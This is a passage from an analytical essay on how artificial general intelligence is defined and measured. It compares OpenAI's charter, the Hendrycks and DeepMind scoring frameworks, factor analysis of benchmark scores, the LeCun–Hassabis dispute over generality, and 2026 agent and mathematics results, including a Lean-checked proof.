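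Prices also change when machines take over work. If software makes bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work, and tasks machines can't do become a larger share. A system could therefore fall further short of the charter's definition by doing such work well. Fixing the list of jobs and their value at a particular date would solve this problem, but the charter does not do this.

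The charter also requires autonomy. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately, because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. They think the charter's threshold best matches their exceptional level, two levels above the "Competent AGI" that fits many other definitions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less definite than the charter. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

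### Ten abilities and a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system matches the abilities of a well-educated adult, regardless of what those abilities would earn. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Psychologists built this model using factor analysis, a family of statistical methods for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

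The model has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as remembering a list of words at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. They also divide long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving what is already there. This gives them ten areas, each worth 10 percent of an "AGI score".

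| Area | One of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the missing letter in "do_r" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
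| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that does not fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage within a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

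Nearly all the improvement from GPT-4, released in 2023, to GPT-5, released in 2025, came from mathematics, reasoning, reading and writing, and the new ability to handle pictures and sound. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. They also scored zero for accurate retrieval, because both frequently made things up.

The weights within an area also matter. Inducing a rule from examples, which is close to what the first ARC puzzles test, counts for 4 percent of the total score. The sorting task, in which the player must work out an unstated rule after being told only whether each move was right, counts for 1 percent. Chollet would give this kind of learning far more weight. A system that learned new rules perfectly but knew very little could not score well here.

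Hendrycks and colleagues present the tasks as specifications that anyone can check by hand, so two graders may arrive at different scores. They prefer this to a fixed set of questions because automatic tests usually cover too little of the ability they are meant to measure. They advise graders to reword the questions or use similar new ones, since companies sometimes train models on test questions. They also warn that the tests assume English and sample only some subjects. A score of 100 percent means mastering every area tested, which is a higher standard than a college degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition does not require a system to act on its own initiative but leaves unclear whether doing a task when prompted is enough.

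In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, also used the original scores. The 57 percent figure therefore describes a model from 2025 and does not show how close the newest systems are to general intelligence.

Weighting all areas equally is also a choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but its formula for generality gives half the weight to moving and sensing and half to the average of four cognitive areas. A chatbot with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50 percent, while the ten-area scheme would not lower its score for lacking a body.

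### Two systems that score 90

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for storing memories, which means it gets full marks in the other nine areas. A system that gets 9 out of 10 in every area would have the same total, so the total can't be used to decide which of the two is more general.

| | Even system | Uneven system |
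|---|---|---|
| Scores | 9 in all ten areas | 10 in nine areas, 0 in memory storage |
| Total | 90 | 90 |
| Areas with full marks | 0 | 9 |
| Lowest score | 9 | 0 |

The total gives a tie, and counting the areas with full marks favours the uneven system. But real tasks combine abilities. Understanding a film, for instance, takes sight, hearing and working memory. Suppose that a score of 9 means a 90 percent chance of getting that part of a task right, that the chances are independent, and that a task succeeds only if every part does. If tasks draw on areas at random, the success rates are:

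| Areas a task needs | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 70% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% |

The even system overtakes the uneven one as tasks become more complex. The result also depends on how often people need memory storage. Among tasks that need three areas, the even system does better if more than about 27 percent require memory storage. The uneven system will better serve someone who asks only quick, separate questions, but it will be useless to someone who wants a colleague that can learn a job over several weeks.

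If generality means covering the range of human abilities, the even system is more general. It makes more mistakes on short tasks, but it has some chance at every kind of task, while the uneven system has no chance at a large class of tasks that any adult can do. A scoring rule can require this breadth. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) judges each family of abilities by a system's worst result on the tests for it and requires a minimum in every family. With a minimum of 8 out of 10, the even system passes and the uneven one fails. But under this rule, a single low score can hide all the other results. A system with nine 10s and a 7 would also fail, though it might be more useful than the even system for almost any purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

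The zero is also open to question, because users can paste an entire history into a model's prompt or let it search a file of old notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long prompts take a lot of computation and stop working when a task needs weeks of accumulated detail, and that looking up documents is no substitute for learning from experience. But people also rely on notebooks and diaries without being considered less general, so a fair comparison has to give the person and the machine the same help.

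### Profiles in place of a total

In Google DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would usually test a system together with its built-in tools. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness (the software and tools around it), as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some tests would also no longer measure what they were designed to, because a system that can search the internet can answer history questions without remembering the answers. They require, at a minimum, that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

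Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. This list gives more prominence to attention, self-monitoring and dealing with people than Hendrycks and colleagues' list does. It doesn't count speed as a separate faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. It includes forgetting, because a system that keeps outdated information may have trouble finding what it needs.

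The procedure has three steps:

1. Testers give the system many private tasks for each faculty, in different formats, and an independent group checks the tasks and results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of those adults the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty.

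The result is a profile across ten faculties, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system below the human median in any faculty will struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half of the people sampled in each faculty.

Being above the median in all ten faculties is a higher standard than it may seem. Only one person in 1,024 would meet it if the faculties were unrelated, and half of all people would if the faculties always rose and fell together. The true share is somewhere in between, so a system that meets the standard has a more even profile than many of the people it is supposed to resemble.

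So far the framework is a plan for measurement. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems, and say that good tests are particularly scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Google announced the framework in March 2026, it also launched a public competition to build the missing tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). A system that plans badly will probably struggle with long projects, but researchers do not yet know how much a weakness in one faculty reduces performance in practical work.

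### How psychologists extract g

The number of people who are above average in everything depends on how strongly human abilities correlate. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. He proposed that a single general ability, g, explained the pattern.

Suppose a thousand people take ten tests. A psychologist first puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The psychologist then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

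The psychologist then finds the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person, while keeping the sum of the squared weights fixed at 1. This is called the first principal component, and it is a simple way to estimate g. If every pair of *n* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, all the weights are equal, and the component accounts for this share of the total variation:

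share = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 55 percent. With no correlation, it is 10 percent, the equivalent of one test. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the share is typically 40 to 60 percent in studies of people. He also reports that independently made sets of tests produce almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and that g predicts success at school and at work.

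These results establish a statistical pattern but not its cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation that doesn't require a general ability. If there are 100 small, unrelated mental skills and each test draws on a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would account for about 55 percent of the variation, well within the range found in human test scores. Another theory is that abilities help each other develop, as when reading improves a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

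The psychologist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that intelligence tests capture the values and conditions of a particular culture. Teenagers now pass calculus courses that would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors, who learned to grow food instead.

### A common factor in language models

Researchers can run the same calculation with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. In a 2024 study that Krakauer summarizes, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. They called this factor achievement rather than intelligence because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge and they found little evidence that the models could reason about new problems.

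Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. His table is 58 percent empty because developers had not published every score. Nineteen models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation in their scores, and all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights.

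This is partly because companies build each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models score higher on everything. To account for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The share fell to 77 percent, so models that score well for their date on one benchmark still tend to score well for their date on the others.

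He also looked at four periods separately, using the four benchmarks for which he had the most data:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that companies first all used larger networks and more data, which improved everything at once, and then began to specialize in reasoning, programming or the use of tools. This may explain the fall, but the evidence for the fall itself is weak. The last row covers four models, too few for a statistical test. For the larger samples, he shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. The first component was always larger than chance could plausibly explain, but he could not confirm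 a second one. Scores near the top of a benchmark also leave little room for models to differ, which can weaken correlations even if no model has specialized.

Krakauer also concludes that gains in one ability come partly at the expense of others, because the remaining correlations between benchmarks were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, after he removed the common factor. But removing the factor itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, so if one is high, the others must be lower on average. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/4, almost exactly what he found. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming, which suggests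 that the models had two partly separate groups of strengths.

### What the factor implies about one model

A common factor describes how the members of a group differ. If three chatbots score 10, 20 and 30 percent on every benchmark, all the correlations between benchmarks are 1 and a single factor explains all the variation, although none of the chatbots is good at anything. If three other chatbots all score 95 percent on every benchmark, there is no variation from which to extract a factor, although each of them does well on the whole set.

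Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. If every model in a group scores zero on a test, the test's correlation with other tests can't be calculated, so the analyst has to leave it out. The remaining tests could show a strong general factor even though every model in the group lacked an ability that adults normally have.

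A model's score on the factor is also relative. On Krakauer's scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 gets 58. OpenAI's o1-preview gets 100, but only because it scored highest of the 19 models, and its score would be lower if Krakauer had included a better one.

The factor does help predict how a model will perform relative to similar models. If a new model beats its contemporaries at mathematics and general knowledge, it will probably beat them at programming too. The cause could be a shared ability, more computing power, better training data or a more thorough effort to do well on popular benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which models' scores closely followed the amount of computation used to train them.

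Krakauer argues that saying models are approaching AGI should mean that one component is coming to dominate these correlations. This would give "general" the meaning it has in psychology, but it gives odd results for machines. If one company improved its model mainly at mathematics and another mainly at programming, the correlation between the two benchmarks could fall even though both models had improved at both. By the definitions of Morris, Hendrycks and Burnell and their colleagues, both models would have moved closer to general intelligence.

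The correlations do matter when human tests are used on machines. A short vocabulary test is some evidence of a person's reasoning ability because the two go together in people, but it is much weaker evidence for a machine that learned its vocabulary from billions of pages of text. Morris and colleagues therefore want researchers to check whether a psychological test is suitable for machines before they use it, and Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard. Psychologists had little reason to include such tasks in tests meant to tell people apart, because nearly everyone would pass.

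## The view that generality is the wrong aim

Definitions based on human abilities take people as the accepted example of general intelligence. In a February 2026 paper, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots, so calling a machine "general" because it matches humans is a contradiction. They want the field to stop aiming at generality. LeCun, the best known of the four, shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he became executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

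### The chess example

People usually call human intelligence general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can plan, move around, use tools and think about abstract ideas, and humans can specialize in anything from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of it.

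Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet writing a program that plays much better than he does is not particularly hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, on a podcast, said people lack the speed and memory to search through the many continuations that good play requires. LeCun thinks that people overlook such weaknesses because they are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine" (quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, 2025), and that there are many problems they cannot imagine.

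The example shows that people do some tasks poorly, which is different from being able to do only a few tasks. Evolution did not prepare Carlsen for chess, but he learned it with the same brain he used to learn to speak and walk. A cheap chess computer plays better than he does but can't do anything else.

### Three criteria for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and assessable. A feasible goal is one that somebody could reach in theory. A consistent definition does not claim to be general while covering only some tasks. An assessable one comes with a clear measure of progress and suggests intermediate goals. They find that the main definitions all fail:

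| Definition | Criterion it fails | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in all computable environments | Feasible | No system with finite resources can do well in so many environments |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Feasible | It asks for performance on all those tasks, not the ability to adapt to them |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility of a well-educated adult | Consistent | Human cognition is not general |
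| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: almost any cognitive task humans can do | Consistent | It covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Consistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Consistent and assessable | It covers only paid work, and testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

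Their argument that generality is infeasible rests partly on the No Free Lunch theorem and partly on a simple calculation. If a system splits a fixed amount of energy evenly among *n* tasks, each task gets 1/*n* of it, which approaches zero as *n* grows. But this assumes that every task needs its own share. For example, the rule for adding bits has eight cases and covers eighteen billion billion sums. The calculation therefore rules out learning infinitely many unrelated tasks, but not a great many tasks that have something in common.

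The verdicts on consistency depend on taking "general" to mean "covering everything", which is not what it means in ordinary use. A general practitioner, for example, does not perform brain surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the complaint that they are quibbling about a word. They reply that the word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe humans are general may settle for imitating them. This is a good reason not to treat human ability as the limit, but it does not make the definitions inconsistent.

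### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It doesn't have to master all of these at once. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs, but object to calling such a system general and to using people as the benchmark.

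They also suggest building it with self-supervised learning and world models. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, without labels from people. A world model predicts how an action will change a situation, so a system can use it to plan. The definition requires neither, and they want researchers to try a variety of designs.

SAI is harder to assess than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Suppose one system learns to translate a new language in 1 day and to weld in 100 days, while another needs 20 days for each. The second system is faster by the ordinary average (20 days against 50.5), but the first is faster by the geometric mean, here the square root of the two times multiplied together (10 days against 20). The ranking depends on the kind of average, and somebody also has to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined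 and mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities. Speed alone also ignores how much a system knew beforehand, which Chollet's formula takes into account.

A system that could learn to outdo people at every human task would satisfy most definitions of AGI, and LeCun expects machines to get that far. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. A contributor to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* therefore describes the reasonable version of his position as purely a complaint about terminology. That is fair as far as the forecast goes, but the advice to measure the speed of learning instead of checking off human skills is a separate matter, and it could be sound even if people are general.

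### General or universal

LeCun's podcast remarks in December 2025 led to a public dispute. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it is learning to solve. But he called brains "extremely general" because they approximate a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He argued that such a system could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Hassabis found it amazing that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

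Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they are not confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They deny that people can do either. Even if the brain approximates a Turing machine, which they say is far from obvious, people have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

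Suppose a doctor has to diagnose a disease from 30 symptoms, each present or absent. There are 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, combinations of symptoms, and a complete rule for diagnosis gives an answer for every one. A doctor can easily learn a rule like "at least three of these five symptoms". But almost all the possible rules have no pattern. To learn one of those, the doctor would have to memorize about a billion separate answers, which would take 34 years at one per second without sleep.

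Goldfeder and colleagues are right that ability in principle is a poor standard. An old office computer could also carry out any computation if somebody kept adding memory, but it would still need a person to find the right program. Speed matters too. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine but usually runs much more slowly, so it might be much less intelligent. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more persuasive, because it concerns what people have done with finite brains.

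### Coin tosses and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky had already argued in 2017 that imperfect generality is still a real difference. Chollet had written an essay denying that general intelligence exists, also on the basis of the No Free Lunch theorem. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky compares four ways of predicting a series of coin tosses:

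1. **A fixed rule** always gives heads a 73 percent chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and useless for most others.
2. **Laplace's rule of succession** learns the bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). If 146 of the first 200 tosses are heads, the result is 147/202, or about 73 percent. If only 14 are heads, it is 15/202, or about 7 percent.
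3. **A person** also notices the order. If the series goes heads, tails, tails, over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads for every toss, while a person soon knows what comes next.
4. **Solomonoff induction** gives more weight to series with short programs, much as AIXI does with environments. No real computer could carry it out either, but in theory it would find patterns that people miss.

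Each method does well in a wider range of environments than the one before it. The No Free Lunch theorem means that none is universal, but our world has patterns, so a million heads in a row make another head more likely. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it would be perverse to deny that some methods are more general than others.

Yudkowsky makes the same argument about species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People have neither instinct, but they can look at both and imagine a giant dam reinforced with a honeycomb. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people learn a huge variety of skills that evolution never prepared them for, and chimpanzees do not. Yudkowsky admits that people are not perfectly general. Somebody can, for example, choose a long random password and publish a scrambled version that is practically impossible to unscramble.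 A tiny program with the password stored in it can then solve a problem that people who don't know the password can't, but this doesn't make people any less different from chimpanzees.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, emphasize how few environments suit us. In interstellar space or the deep sea, almost all of a person's plans would fail. But Yudkowsky points out that people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. They needed spacesuits to do it, which a person who grew up alone could not have designed, so much of the credit belongs to accumulated culture. Still, chimpanzees have lived among people for decades without learning engineering, which suggests that culture needs a brain that can use it.

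### From "not universal" to "not general"

The limits on what people can solve show that generality comes in degrees. The argument that people are not general because they cannot solve every problem works only if "general" means "universal". By the same reasoning, no building would be tall, because every building has a limited height.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach that conclusion although they agree with Goldfeder and colleagues about blind spots. They consider an intelligence more general the more kinds of goals it can achieve and the more kinds of environments it can achieve them in. They don't think degrees of generality form a single scale, because nobody has a neutral way of listing and weighting all the goals and environments. One formula might rate a system at 3.56 while another, equally plausible, gives a very different result. They also see no sharp break between narrow and general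 intelligence, but they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

Even that comparison depends on the level of performance required. A person can competently play chess and do thousands of other things, while the program can only play chess. But if the standard is doing a task better than any human, the program can do one task and the person none. Goldfeder and colleagues make humans seem to lack generality by judging Carlsen against the best machine. That is a reasonable way to judge how well he plays chess, but it doesn't measure the range of things he can do.

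The word can also be meaningful without a sharp boundary. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) treat people as a clear case of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as clearly lacking it, while accepting that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They set aside the view that even people lack general intelligence, and Easwaran considers this the important step in their argument. The facts about human limits do not force anyone to adopt that view, but they are a problem for people who predict the year in which AGI will arrive, because a date depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose.

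### One system or many

Someone could believe in general intelligence and still think it is the wrong thing to build. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that concentrates on one task will usually outperform one that divides its capacity among many. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, which is called negative transfer. AlphaFold made dramatic gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because it was built and trained for that purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore think people should not expect the same AI to predict protein shapes and fold laundry.

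They add that planning in arbitrary environments quickly becomes intractable, and that a specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting what it has to handle. They accept that methods that make good use of added computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. As computers improve, engineers may need to know less about proteins, but in their view a system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

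The best reply is that the cost of learning can be spread across many tasks. Suppose training a general system costs $1 billion and adapting it to each task costs $5 million, while building a specialist from scratch costs $50 million. Specialists are cheaper in total for up to 22 tasks, and the general system is cheaper for 23 or more. LeCun himself hopes for something similar in science, where a generic model trained on many kinds of data could give researchers a good starting point when their own experiment has produced little data. A general system also has an advantage on tasks nobody foresaw, since nobody will have built specialists for them.

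Running costs can reverse the result. A factory that inspects the same part a billion times will probably prefer a small specialized program, even if a general system could do the job on the first day. Some large models combine the two approaches by sending each query to a specialized part of the network, and Goldfeder and colleagues allow that such a model might match a protein specialist. They count this as a victory for specialization, but a customer who can bring any problem to the same model might equally well call it general.

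### Who benefits from the term

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) object to AGI on political grounds. They call it a vague term whose definitions mostly suit people who are trying to build it or belong to a fringe ideology. They argue that it helps technology companies raise money and avoid accountability. They say promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, a huge investment in data centers announced at the White House, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives had passed. They also accuse AGI's promoters of using future abundance as an excuse to neglect present social problems. For example, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that people should not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

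Fortune (2025) supports the financial part of the charge, reporting that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. But a profitable claim can still be true. Gubrud introduced the term in a warning about arms races, and Legg and Hutter published a mathematical definition long before there was a large market for chatbots. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, but that describes how their training begins and gives little indication of how many tasks they can do afterwards.

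Rejecting the term can be good for business too. 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that Alexandre Lebrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, opposed using "AGI". It suggests that he may have been positioning the company as an alternative that puts science first. AMI Labs develops world models, the approach that LeCun and his co-authors recommend in their paper on SAI. This possible commercial motive does not refute the paper, just as OpenAI's need for investment does not refute OpenAI's forecasts.

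Hanna and Bender's charge is strongest when a promise of AGI replaces an argument about policy. Suppose a company tells a legislator that AGI will solve homelessness and that regulation would delay it. The legislator can ask which tasks the system will do, how well and at what cost. If the company cannot answer, the legislator has no reason to give up the regulation.

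## Whether today's learned systems are general

GPS, MYCIN and Cyc failed on problems their programmers had not prepared them for. Nobody writes a language model's knowledge by hand, so the critics' complaint about those programs cannot apply to it unchanged. But a learned system may still fail when its domain widens, miss what is relevant to a problem, depend on abstractions that people supplied, or be unable to form its own.

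### When the domain widens

MYCIN could not answer a question about cars, whereas a language model will attempt almost anything a user can put into words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers this breadth enough to call the models general. He argues, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that predicting the next word is a single task but doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

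As Yudkowsky pointed out about generic tools, attempting a task is different from doing it well. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. The figures below come from OpenAI, except the Humanity's Last Exam score, for which AGI Society names no source.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
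| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes with many steps | 41.4% |

吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, attributes the spread to how clear the task is. Astra approaches or beats people when the rules are clear and someone can verify the answer, but often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague. This explanation fits the top and bottom rows better than the middle. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions with definite answers, yet Astra scored lower on it than on operating a computer. Percentages from different tests are also hard to compare, because some designers choose harder tasks.

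ShellBench tests everyday work more directly. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes its 100 tasks, which are short requests set in a realistic clutter of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and calendar exports. Agents, meaning models that carry out a job through many actions of their own, fail about four in ten of these tasks on average, even with the leading models. OpenAI's figures for its own research work vary more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a trained model).

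MYCIN failed at everything outside its subject. An agent that completes six in ten office tasks has no such clear limit, and its user may not know in advance which tasks it will fail.

Demanding more reliability reduces what an agent can do. 虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours if it has to succeed only half the time, but for just 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. Some drop is inevitable, since a longer job offers more chances to go wrong. But if the risk of failure were the same in every minute, the second figure would be much higher (ln is the natural logarithm):

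720 minutes × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 232 minutes

The reported figure is less than a third of that, so job length can't be the whole explanation. Some short jobs are probably very hard for Astra, and some long ones easy.

### Proofs that nobody had prepared

Critics said that an inference engine solves only the kinds of problem its programmers have already analysed. Mathematics now provides good evidence that learned systems can do more, because some have solved problems that no one had solved before, so their programmers could not have built in the solutions.

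On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

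Other results that year covered more of the subject. 黄 (2026) reports in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that one of its internal models had written, some with proofs that a computer can check. In September the company had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to AGI Society, OpenAI attributes the proposed proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalize and verify it. The work is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's ability to build capable models than of Astra's abilities.

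These results refute the idea that a learned system can only repeat solutions people already know. They are weaker evidence about breadth, because mathematics is exactly defined. Minsky's complaint that rules accumulate exceptions never applied much to mathematics, since a valid proof about all prime numbers holds for every prime. It applies more to tasks such as running an office, where an unusual client can make a sound plan fail.

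### What Lean contributed

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too.

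Lean is a symbolic inference system. A user writes definitions and the steps of a proof, and Lean checks that each step follows by fixed rules from what is already there. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Call the numbers 2*m* and 2*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers.
2. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*).
3. Since *m* + *n* is a whole number, the sum is even.

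Lean can confirm this argument, but someone has to think of writing the sum as 2(*m* + *n*). Lean also has procedures that find routine steps like this one. They did not find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although Lean had existed for more than a decade.

Lean applies the same rules to geometry, prime numbers or anything else that mathematicians can state precisely. It therefore has the wide scope that defenders of logic claimed for inference, and the limitation that Yudkowsky described when he distinguished genericity from generality. Claude could propose intermediate results and ideas, which an inference engine does not do by itself. But language models sometimes make things up, and mathematicians would have had good reason to distrust a proof of this length without an independent check.

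For this proof, Claude, a learned system, wrote the symbols and Lean, a symbolic system, checked them. The work combined two approaches that were once seen as rival routes to general intelligence. The critics' best-supported complaint about symbolic AI was that people had to supply a program's symbols, and that complaint largely doesn't apply here. People still did some of the preparation, since Lean's users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems.

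### Work that no computer can mark

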